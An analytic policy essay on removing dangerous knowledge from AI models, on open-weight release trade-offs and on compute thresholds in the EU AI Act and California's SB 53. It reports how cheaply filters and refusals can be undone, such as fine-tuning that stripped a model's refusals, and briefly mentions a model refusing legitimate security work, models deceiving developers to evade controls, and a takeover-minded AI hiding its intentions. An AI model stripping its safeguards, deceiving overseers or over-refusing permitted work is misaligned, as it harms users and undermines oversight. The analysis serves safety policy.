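GRAM came very close to filtering on every measure, while removing knowledge from a finished model was almost completely reversible. But even the filtered models had a compute ratio of 0.78 on topics they had never trained on, because continuing a story about aliens mostly takes ordinary English. The ratio therefore understates how much specialised knowledge a model has lost, and it can't show whether the model has lost enough to be safe.

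When developers decide how often the shared weights should learn from restricted text, they have to choose between a cleaner separation and a more capable model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simplified account in which these weights are always frozen on such text. When Roland and colleagues did this with the stories, the ratio fell to 0.69 on removed topics, but it also fell on kept topics, to 0.88. When they never froze the shared weights, the ratio rose to 0.89 on removed topics and 1.04 on kept topics.

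The second experiment used the four realistic subjects and a model with 800 million parameters. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, on both the kept and the removed subjects. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, and GRAM needed one run. Fine-tuned add-ons did about as well as GRAM here and also need only one large model. But switching on several at once made the model worse, while GRAM's modules could be combined freely.

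GRAM did best when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels and trained a model with 400 million parameters. With all four modules deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which had to treat the unlabelled text as harmless. Absorption probably explains this. However, the missing labels were chosen at random, and a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in other languages or with unusual vocabulary.

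Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The larger the model, the further it fell behind the baseline on removed subjects. This relative result is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. If a developer keeps building larger models, a future core without its virology module could be as good at virology as an earlier complete model.

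The test of whether an attacker could restore a removed subject was small, using about half a million tokens per subject. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, but this doesn't show that either would stop a determined attacker. Roland and colleagues say their test models a limited adversary, and they expect that more text or computing power would partly restore the subject.

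All these results measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks. Nobody has shown that the separation survives the training that turns such a model into a chat assistant. Some subjects may also be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate, much as Goedecke doubts that reasoning can be separated from facts. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

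If GRAM does work at full size, developers could use it in two ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps every module and switches them on for approved customers. With an open-weight model, the developer has to delete the restricted modules before release, since anyone who downloads a module can switch it on. Either way, the developer keeps the complete model. The public gets a safer core, and the dangerous capability becomes more concentrated than if everyone had the same weights.

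### Looking the knowledge up or working it out again

A reader of Roland and colleagues' work asked on the forum LessWrong whether GRAM would still be useful once models could keep learning after training and work out missing knowledge for themselves. The same question applies to filtering.

A reply gave two reasons to think removal would still help. The developer of a closed model can monitor the context and step in when a user starts feeding the model large amounts of virology. Also, a model that has to read millions of tokens before answering needs much more computing power than one that already has the knowledge.

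The first reason doesn't help with open-weight models, because nobody monitors a model that runs on someone's own machine. The second applies to both kinds, but a delay and a larger bill deter a casual user more than a patient one. The delay and the bill may also shrink quickly. Someone who has collected the right documents can index them and reuse them for every question, or fine-tune the model on them and avoid the long context.

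Whether a model can work out removed knowledge again depends on the kind of knowledge. A model that had never read about bridges could derive much of bridge design from physics but, as Li's argument about isolated facts implies, not the length of a particular bridge. Removal should therefore last longest for results that can be found only by experiment. It should help least with conclusions that follow from ordinary science, because the core model must keep that science to be useful.

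Filtering keeps even an experimental result from the model only if the model can't look it up. A published paper removed from the training data is still in the library and often on the web. The knowledge most worth removing is therefore specific, hard to derive and hard to find elsewhere, which is a much smaller category than "virology" or "cybersecurity".

This argument has not been tested on strong reasoning models, where it matters most. O'Brien and colleagues' models were not trained as chatbots or agents, and Roland and colleagues' largest had 5 billion parameters. A direct test would be to give general textbooks and a search engine to a strong reasoning model with a subject removed, and measure how long it took to match the complete model on that subject.

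### Filtering in open-weight protein models

Some of the most sensitive AI tools in biology are protein language models, which train on the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins instead of on ordinary text. They are much smaller than chat models, and their developers usually release the weights. Several developers have left data on viruses out of the training set as a precaution. The UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* that developers have sometimes used such filtering to justify an open release.

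Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, trained a family of these models with and without proteins from viruses. The largest had 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models' predictions about viral proteins worse and had little effect on their predictions about other proteins. As in Roland and colleagues' work, the difference grew with model size.

Further training on the missing data reversed the filter's effect, restoring the lost performance at every model size tested. Larger models cost more to restore, which favours the defender, but the computing for even the largest cost at most about $80. An attacker would also need the missing data and some skill in training models. The tests measured predictions about proteins, and a model that does well on them can't necessarily help anyone cause harm.

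A developer who releases a filtered model can fairly say that it is less useful for work on viruses as released, but these results don't show that it will stay that way. Filtering is a good reason to think that an ordinary user won't come across a dangerous ability by accident, but it gives little assurance that a funded and competent group couldn't restore that ability.

### Rebuilding restricted tools

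Other developers keep their biological tools closed. They may publish a paper describing the tool but withhold its code and weights, either to sell access or to prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) raises the concern that such restrictions could fail if an AI agent can rebuild the tool from public information.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three tools of increasing complexity, of which the simplest was closed and the other two were open. Four coding agents, two of them running on open-weight models, tried to rebuild the tools from either a paper's short summary or its full text. They had training data, a single AI chip and 12 hours, but no internet access. The researchers compared each rebuilt tool with the original on one selected function.

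All four agents roughly matched the closed tool on that function, with average scores between 99% and 102% of the original's. They did so even when given only the summary. Withholding the code, the weights and most of the paper therefore gave this function almost no protection against someone who had the data. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5, also matched the second tool, while the others mostly did not.

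No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highly by returning known structures instead of building a tool that could generate new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempts reached about 60% of the original tool's score, but their results had an unnaturally narrow range.

Attempts were inexpensive, averaging about $13 to $31 depending on the tool, but a real attempt would also require finding or collecting training data, which the agents didn't have to do. A copy could also match a tool's score without reproducing everything the tool can do. Scores on the closed tool were so close to the maximum that they could hardly be used to tell a good copy from an excellent one. The agents may have remembered parts of the two open tools from their own training, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence of this.

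The researchers also tried to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. This closed model's safeguards therefore hindered rebuilding a tool, at least for people who hadn't tried to get around them. An attacker could instead use one of the open-weight agents that accepted the task. The best of these, Kimi K3, matched the closed tool and averaged 92% of the original's score on the second tool when it had the full paper.

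### What has to be restricted besides the weights

Restricting the weights of one model does little if people can get the same capability from other parts of a system. The developer of a closed model can restrict several of these parts together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a developer could filter dual-use knowledge out of the core model and put it in a separate database, which the model could search only when working for a trusted user, such as a biosecurity laboratory. The developer could correct entries, log every search and withdraw access, none of which is possible with knowledge in released weights. But this works only if untrusted users can't supply the same documents themselves, so the developer also has to monitor what they put in the model's context.

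The developer of an open-weight model can restrict it only before release, by deciding what to leave out. After that, any restriction has to come from whoever controls what was left out. Limits on computing power would be a poor restriction, since $50 or $80 buys enough for the attacks described here. Skill is becoming a weaker barrier too, because coding agents can do much of the work of building and training a model.

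Controlling access to specialised data looks more promising. Restoring a filtered model requires text or sequences on the missing subject, and the agents that rebuilt biological tools were given their training data. Owners of new and unusually sensitive data could share it only with vetted researchers, and operators of specialised tools could check who uses them and why. Neither measure can recall data that is already public, and both would slow down people who develop vaccines or study outbreaks.

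Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that tool developers may also have to publish less about how their tools work. It is unclear how much this would help, because in their own experiment the agents matched the closed tool from a summary alone. Repeating the experiment without supplying the data would show whether withholding data protects a tool better than withholding its description.

Somebody also has to decide who counts as trusted. Stanger objected when Anthropic alone chose about 50 partners for its strongest model, and a company that controlled a virology module or database would have the same kind of power over researchers. A university laboratory in a small country could have a good reason to use it and still struggle to get approval. An independent body could set the criteria and hear appeals, which would keep the dangerous knowledge restricted without letting the company that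 owns it decide who gets access.

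## The case for and against releasing capable open-weight models as a shared base

A developer who has filtered out virology, or deleted a restricted module, still has to decide whether to release the rest of the model. Once the weights are released, anyone can build their own system around them, with whatever tools and safeguards they choose. This decision became more important during 2026, because large companies have built products on open-weight models, and the best of these models are now only months behind the best closed ones.

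### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. The estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which tested GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 separate tasks in areas such as cryptography, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in the attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

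In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. On its general index, Epoch AI had found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of the year.

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the leading American one was Amazon's Ergo.

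| Source | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General index | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Furniture assembly | Open-weight models in general | About 7 months |
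| Raschka, December | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General index | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The figures differ partly because the researchers tested different skills and models and counted time differently. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the model it had matched when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind the same model on 3 December. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use, which leaves out Anthropic's Mythos models, since only selected partners had access to them.

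The measured lag also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by roughly four to six months when the questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so Raschka's three months is probably near the short end of the plausible range. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* estimates a lag of 6 to 18 months.

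Even if open-weight models lag closed ones by only a short time, the difference in ability can be large when closed models have just improved sharply, as they did in cyber skills in April 2026. Open-weight models later made similar progress. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and that the cyber gap has broadly held since July. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold two models, including Mythos 5, from all foreigners. Five months later, anyone in the world could download a model that matched Mythos 5 on these tests.

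### Who builds on these models

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report by their Republican chairs on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the three companies they examined:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
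- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its code editor Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the base.

US companies used Chinese open-weight models for mostly practical reasons, which Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises as low price, easy customisation and good performance. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models. Downloads give a rough idea. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairs put Chinese models' share of downloads from the leading repository at 41% over a year. Luong (2026),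 in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face.

The chairs compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They warn that Chinese developers are losing money with state support and have begun to change their licences, so some large commercial users must now negotiate separate terms. They also worry that a model is hard to trace once a company has adapted and renamed it, as Anysphere did.

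The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but that it could move most other uses elsewhere almost immediately. A model on American servers doesn't have to send data to China, and a company can keep using its copy whatever happens to later licences. The difficulty of tracing models is a better argument, because a customer can't assess a core model without knowing which one it is. The chairs also want an American alternative. When they wrote, the top American open-weight model ranked tenth, according to Bot Mutiny. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later.

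### How a released model gains abilities

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it with the tools and harnesses available at the time. After release, the weights stay the same, but people keep building better systems around them, such as the evolved harness that improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on Terminal-Bench 2.

People can also train released weights further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after the first stage. K3.1 Pro scored 61% on the company's own test of long coding tasks, up from 56% for K3. Moonshot did this work itself, but anyone with enough computing power could have started from the same public weights. Anysphere did much the same with another Moonshot model.

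Low running costs also let attackers make more attempts. In AISI's tests, one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and about $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one attempt with Opus cost as much as about 71 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress in each attempt, and repeated attempts often fail in the same way. But extra attempts are useful when success can be checked reliably, and an attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked.

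People can combine separately released models and tools into a system that none of the developers tested. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a free AI program for testing computer security, with a DeepSeek model as its core.

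The developer of a closed model can retest it when a powerful new tool appears and restrict it if necessary, but the developer of an open-weight model has to predict, before release, what people will be able to add to it over several years. Even tests with current tools can miss some of what a model can do. AISI, for example, thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't adapt its test setup to them.

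This growth has limits. Better systems have so far added about as much as one new generation of models. Defenders' tools also improve.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it doesn't

In an invented example, a certain kind of attack has a 2.0% chance of succeeding this year with existing models, websites and books, and a 2.3% chance if a developer releases a new model. The marginal risk of the release is the difference, 0.3 percentage points. Attributing the whole 2.3% to the release would include risk that exists without it.

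Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain can show how marginal risk changes as tools improve. Suppose a model without tools would need 100 units of training compute to carry out some dangerous task. The best existing open-weight model was trained with 4 units, and a developer is considering releasing one trained with 10. Today's tools have a gain of 5 on this task, which means they improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by five would. In two years, better tools will have a gain of 12.

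| Model | Without tools | With today's tools | With tools in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already available | 4 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 12 = 48 |
| New release | 10 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 12 = 120 |

Today neither model reaches 100, so a test before release would correctly find that the new model can't do the task. To reach 100, the new model needs tools with a gain of 100/10 = 10, and the older one needs a gain of 25. In two years, tools are good enough for the new model to do the task but not for the older one, so the release added a danger that didn't exist on the day of the test.

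If another developer releases a model with 15 units in the second year, that model reaches 15 × 12 = 180 with the same tools. The first release then adds little risk for this task, because anyone who wants to do it would choose the newer model. So an old open-weight model can become less important even as better tools make it more capable.

Real abilities don't appear at a fixed threshold, and a tool may improve a model's performance on dangerous tasks more or less than on harmless ones. A developer could still test a model with the best current tools and leave a safety margin for better ones.

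An assessment of marginal risk depends heavily on what counts as already available. Anthropic argued from marginal risk when it defended Claude Fable 5 by pointing out that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could produce the same exploit code. Once one capable model is public, every developer can make this argument. If ten successive releases each add 0.3 percentage points of risk, each increase looks minor, but together they add 3 points. Developers should therefore also compare the risk after a new release with the risk at a fixed earlier date.

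### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's answer

In the summer of 2026, reports suggested that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies responded with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

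Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thinks banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to stop criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses. He instead wants to keep advanced chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

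Both sides have money at stake. Among the letter's first signatories, NVIDIA sells the chips that run open-weight models, Microsoft sells cloud services, Dell sells servers, Meta and Mistral have released open-weight models, and CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open models undercut its prices. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei says protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal, but his proposals on chips and distillation would also hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. OpenAI and Google also earn money from closed models but signed the letter, though it doesn't commit them to anything.

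Three individual writers add arguments that the companies leave out:

- Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes a large shared research programme outside the leading companies. He co-founded Databricks, which sells data and AI services, and the search company Perplexity, which signed the letter.
- Ben Brooks, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), argues that developers should be free to release even the most capable models unless there is good evidence of a serious risk. He used to run public policy at Stability AI, which releases open-weight image models.
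- Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, is neutral. He has no obvious commercial interest, but he belongs to the AI safety movement that some supporters of open weights suspect of wanting a ban.

### Competition and freedom from lock-in

The signatories argue that open weights let many organisations build on advanced models without training their own, which lowers prices and keeps customers from depending on one supplier. Two events in 2026 support their argument. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and Cursor lost access to OpenAI's models after changing owners. Neither could have happened to a company running its own copy of an open-weight model. Alexander thinks open weights may determine whether people enter a future full of AI as "free yeomen" who own their tools or as "corporate serfs" who use them on a company's terms.

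Amodei accepts that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" and give customers more control. The main limit on these benefits is the cost of running the models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, the base of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, these take up 1,400 gigabytes, so most companies would have to rent hardware from a cloud provider. They would still be better off than with a closed model, because several providers can offer the same weights and compete on price.

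Customers also depend on somebody continuing to release new open-weight models. A company can keep its copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro forever, but in a year it may need something better. If the next version is closed or has a licence it can't accept, the company has to choose between keeping an ageing core model and renting access to a newer one.

### Outside inspection and single points of failure

The signatories also argue that open weights let many more people look for faults. AISI agrees that some safety research requires access to the weights. Yu and colleagues, for example, needed it for their experiments on models with their refusals removed.

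Inspecting a model can reveal behaviour that its developer would prefer to hide. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Users of a closed model have few ways to detect such a change, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same unless its owner changes it.

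Amodei thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. He has a point that finding a fault is different from fixing it. A researcher who finds a way around a closed model's refusals can report it, and the developer can add a filter that applies to every user. If the model has open weights, the developer can publish a better version, but people who want to misuse the model will keep the old one. Inspection therefore does more to help honest users choose and repair a model than to prevent deliberate misuse.

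The signatories describe a small number of closed models as "single points of failure", because a breach or fault in one would affect everyone who relies on it. The break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's test environment, shows that closed models can cause harm outside their developer's systems. But a popular open-weight model can also become a single point of failure. If a Qwen model has a hidden fault, many of its modified versions may inherit it, and nobody can update all the copies. Several independent base models, open or closed, would reduce this risk.

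### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

According to the signatories, defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and open weights provide them, especially for organisations that closed developers overlook. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, which left out most hospitals, small companies and volunteers who maintain free software. Closed models can also refuse legitimate security work, as Fable 5 did more often after Anthropic tightened its filter.

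Selective access, unlike an open release, gives defenders time to find vulnerabilities before attackers have a similar model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during that time. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they judged that GLM-5.3 also had strong cyber capabilities. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison, but the US standards institute NIST also identified GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

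Even when attackers and defenders have equal access to a model, attackers may benefit sooner. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes its security fixes before all users have received them. GLM-5.3 turned the published fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users, for roughly $1,000 per version. Giving Mozilla the same model doesn't solve this, because Mozilla already has the fixes and needs to deliver them faster.

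So the argument about defenders is right in the long run for software that people can repair and update quickly. It is weaker in the first months after a release and for equipment that nobody updates, such as old medical devices. A developer could get some of both benefits by giving defenders access first and publishing the weights some months later. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 12 days after launching the model, which was too soon for most organisations to find and repair many flaws.

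### Removable safeguards and no recall

The main argument against releasing a dangerous model is that its developer loses control of it. Removing its refusals can also be cheap. According to Bot Mutiny, the House chairs reported that further training, estimated to cost $4,400, reduced GLM-5.3's refusals from about 95% of harmful requests to between 3% and 6%. Some models refuse few harmful requests even without such training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI.

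Brooks replies that the model's developer is only one of many parties who can prevent harm. Banks can block payments, social media companies can remove content, software companies can fix flaws, and suppliers of dangerous materials can check their customers. He is right that safeguards on models shouldn't be the only protection, and these other protections work against misuse of both closed and open models. But they cost money and take time to strengthen, so they are only a good reason to release a model where they already work.

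Brooks also wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave criminals "only negligible advantages". Models have since improved, and this claim no longer holds in cybersecurity, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show.

Developers can remove some dangerous abilities before release instead of relying on refusals. Maier notes that Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so it kept considerable skill at attacking networks. Someone could also try to train the removed ability back in, which costs little if suitable data are available.

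Alexander has a different reason not to restrict open weights yet. He expects criminals to use them for hacking that causes billions of dollars in damage, after which governments will quickly ban them. He would rather wait for this than use the AI safety movement's influence to push for a ban he thinks would fail today. He makes an exception for an AI that tries to take over, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready. Even then, he thinks the closed developers' lead of about six months would give people time to prepare, if the closed models were safe.

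Under Alexander's plan, a ban after the first disaster would stop new releases but leave every earlier model in circulation, and tools for those models would keep improving. If better tools add only about one generation of progress, as they have so far, the danger may be manageable and the plan could still work. If they add much more, the ban would come too late.

### Biology

Defenders can fix software in days, but they cannot protect people from a new disease that quickly. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone create a pandemic with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if it went well. If so, giving the same model to attackers and defenders would mostly help attackers. He presents this as a risk to test for before release, and does not claim that current models can provide such help.

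Alexander finds some comfort in the past incompetence of bioterrorists. In a list of attacks by people outside governments, the median attack killed no one. He argues that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably prompt governments to act before a catastrophe. He admits that attempts are rare and AI is improving quickly, so a catastrophic attack might happen without a small one first.

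If attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, and AI takes six months to go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous, the chance of at least one attempt in that period is 1 − e^(−0.25), or roughly 22%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more common as well as more deadly. If they became four times as common, the chance would rise to 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. (These rates are also invented.) Even at that rate, there would be no warning more than a third of the time, and any warning would come too late to recall the weights.

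This makes biology the best reason to withhold a model, if tests show that the model adds much to what people can already do. It is not a good reason to withhold every capable model, because one with no useful knowledge of dangerous biology and no access to the specialised tools and data adds little risk of this kind.

### The analogy with open-source software

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. The comparison works well for using and adapting models. Airbnb can customise Qwen and run it on servers of its choice, much as companies do with the free operating system Linux. In both cases a business can keep working if the original developer loses interest.

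Open weights are harder to inspect than source code, which a programmer can read to find the faulty line and change it. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, so researchers mostly have to test how the model behaves or use methods that reveal only part of what it has learned.

Open-weight models differ from Linux most in who can make the next version. A volunteer with a laptop can improve Linux, and the maintainers can add the improvement to the shared copy. People have made more than 100,000 versions of Qwen, but there is no comparably simple way to merge their improvements into the next base model. Konwinski estimates that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. Alexander slightly overstates the limits of open weights in saying that people can use such a model but not improve on it as a frontier laboratory could. Anysphere turned a Moonshot model into a better coding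 model for its own product, though it still needed Moonshot to train the base.

Open-weight models therefore depend on a few rich companies or governments that are willing to give away expensive work. Brooks accepts that they may do so only for a time, citing examples from 2025 such as Meta's delay of its largest open model. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found in December 2025 that Chinese developers had several ways to earn money from open-weight models but that it was uncertain whether these would last. Nathan Lambert also thinks the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026). He adds that closed developers may gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines receives much less of this feedback.

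Konwinski proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and public funders would share computing power and researchers. He concedes that it couldn't match the largest private budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards ideas that the companies overlook. A commons could keep producing base models if companies stopped. These models would probably be well behind the frontier, but they would be good enough for many uses.

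### A modest core or a release at the frontier

The arguments for and against releasing open weights apply differently to a modest core model with strong tools than to a model that matches the best closed ones.

| Argument | Modest core with strong tools | Release at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and lock-in | Strong for routine work | Strong for the hardest work too, but few can afford to run the model |
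| Outside inspection | Useful, though similar models are already public | More useful, because new abilities and faults appear here first |
| Defenders' access | Useful for routine security work | Valuable to small defenders, but attackers get the model on the same day |
| Removable safeguards and no recall | Little added risk if equal models are already public | Serious if the model has a new dangerous ability |
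| Biology | Depends mostly on outside tools and data | Could outweigh all the benefits, depending on test results |

The case for releasing a modest core model is strong. Airbnb's support assistant and the bank's mortgage assistant don't need the most capable model, and open weights give their owners privacy and a choice of suppliers. Much of what such a system can do comes from its tools, whose owners can refuse or withdraw access. A developer should still test a modest core with the strongest tools available.

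What counts as a modest model also changes quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer match the abilities of a frontier model within a year of its release. A developer therefore can't treat a model as safe just because it is small or behind the leaders, and has to compare its abilities with those of models that are already public.

Releasing a frontier model has larger benefits but also more uncertainty. Brooks and Amodei disagree about how much evidence should justify a restriction, but both accept a role for testing. Brooks would accept a requirement for independent tests and a documented decision before release, and Amodei would let test results decide whether an open model is too risky. They disagree mainly about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Brooks would allow the release in that case, because a restriction has definite drawbacks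 and the harm it is meant to prevent is uncertain.

That is a reasonable rule when people can repair the harm or withdraw the product. A developer can withdraw a closed model but not published weights, so inconclusive tests are a better reason to delay publishing weights than to keep a model off the market altogether. During a delay of a few months, customers could use the model through its developer's service while defenders fixed software and outsiders tested the model with new tools. The drawback is that customers would depend on that developer for longer, which is a serious problem if the delay has no fixed end. The case for waiting is strongest when a model has a dangerous ability that no public model has, and it weakens as soon as somebody else releases an equivalent model.

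## How tests and laws treat the system around a model

A government that wants developers to test models before release needs a rule for which models to test. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both start with training compute. That figure covers only the core model, so connecting tools doesn't change it.

### The thresholds in Europe and California

Both laws count the arithmetic operations used in training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for the AI Act explains that the Act presumes a model trained with more than 10^25 operations to be as capable as the most advanced models. Such a model counts as having systemic risk, meaning it could cause harm across the whole EU, for example to public health or safety. Its provider, the organisation that puts it on the market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce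 the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. These duties also apply to open-weight models. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer operations if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. Those that took in more than $500 million the year before, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

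Neither number appears to have changed. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the eight main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) don't include a change to the threshold. A 2026 summary in the National Law Review still gives California's threshold as 10^26. California may go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53.

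The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out how the state will review its definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department has to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on compute meets the first two criteria fairly well. Before training, a developer knows roughly how many operations the run will take, but not how well the model will perform in a harness that nobody has built yet.

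### A system that crosses no threshold

Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations. (The figures are invented.) It adds a search engine, a notes folder and a harness that makes ten attempts at each task and tests the results.

- Training compute of the core model: 4 × 10^24
- Training compute added by the company: 0
- Total: 4 × 10^24, which is 40% of the European threshold and 4% of California's

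If these additions have a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some task, the system does that task as well as a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold. A company that trained such a model would have to notify the Commission, but this company doesn't have to. The ten attempts also use computing power, but neither law counts the computing power used to run a model.

The comparison holds for only one task, so the company's system is probably less dangerous overall than a model with five times the training compute. But if that task is finding flaws in software, it may be enough to make the system dangerous.

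SB 53 excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute to it, so a developer can't ignore a danger just because someone would need a harness to cause it. The law also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, which is a simple test of marginal risk.

SB 53's rules on incidents are narrower. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously hurt, or of over $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer must report it only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the break-in at Hugging Face, so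 it may not have qualified. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### How EU law separates models from systems

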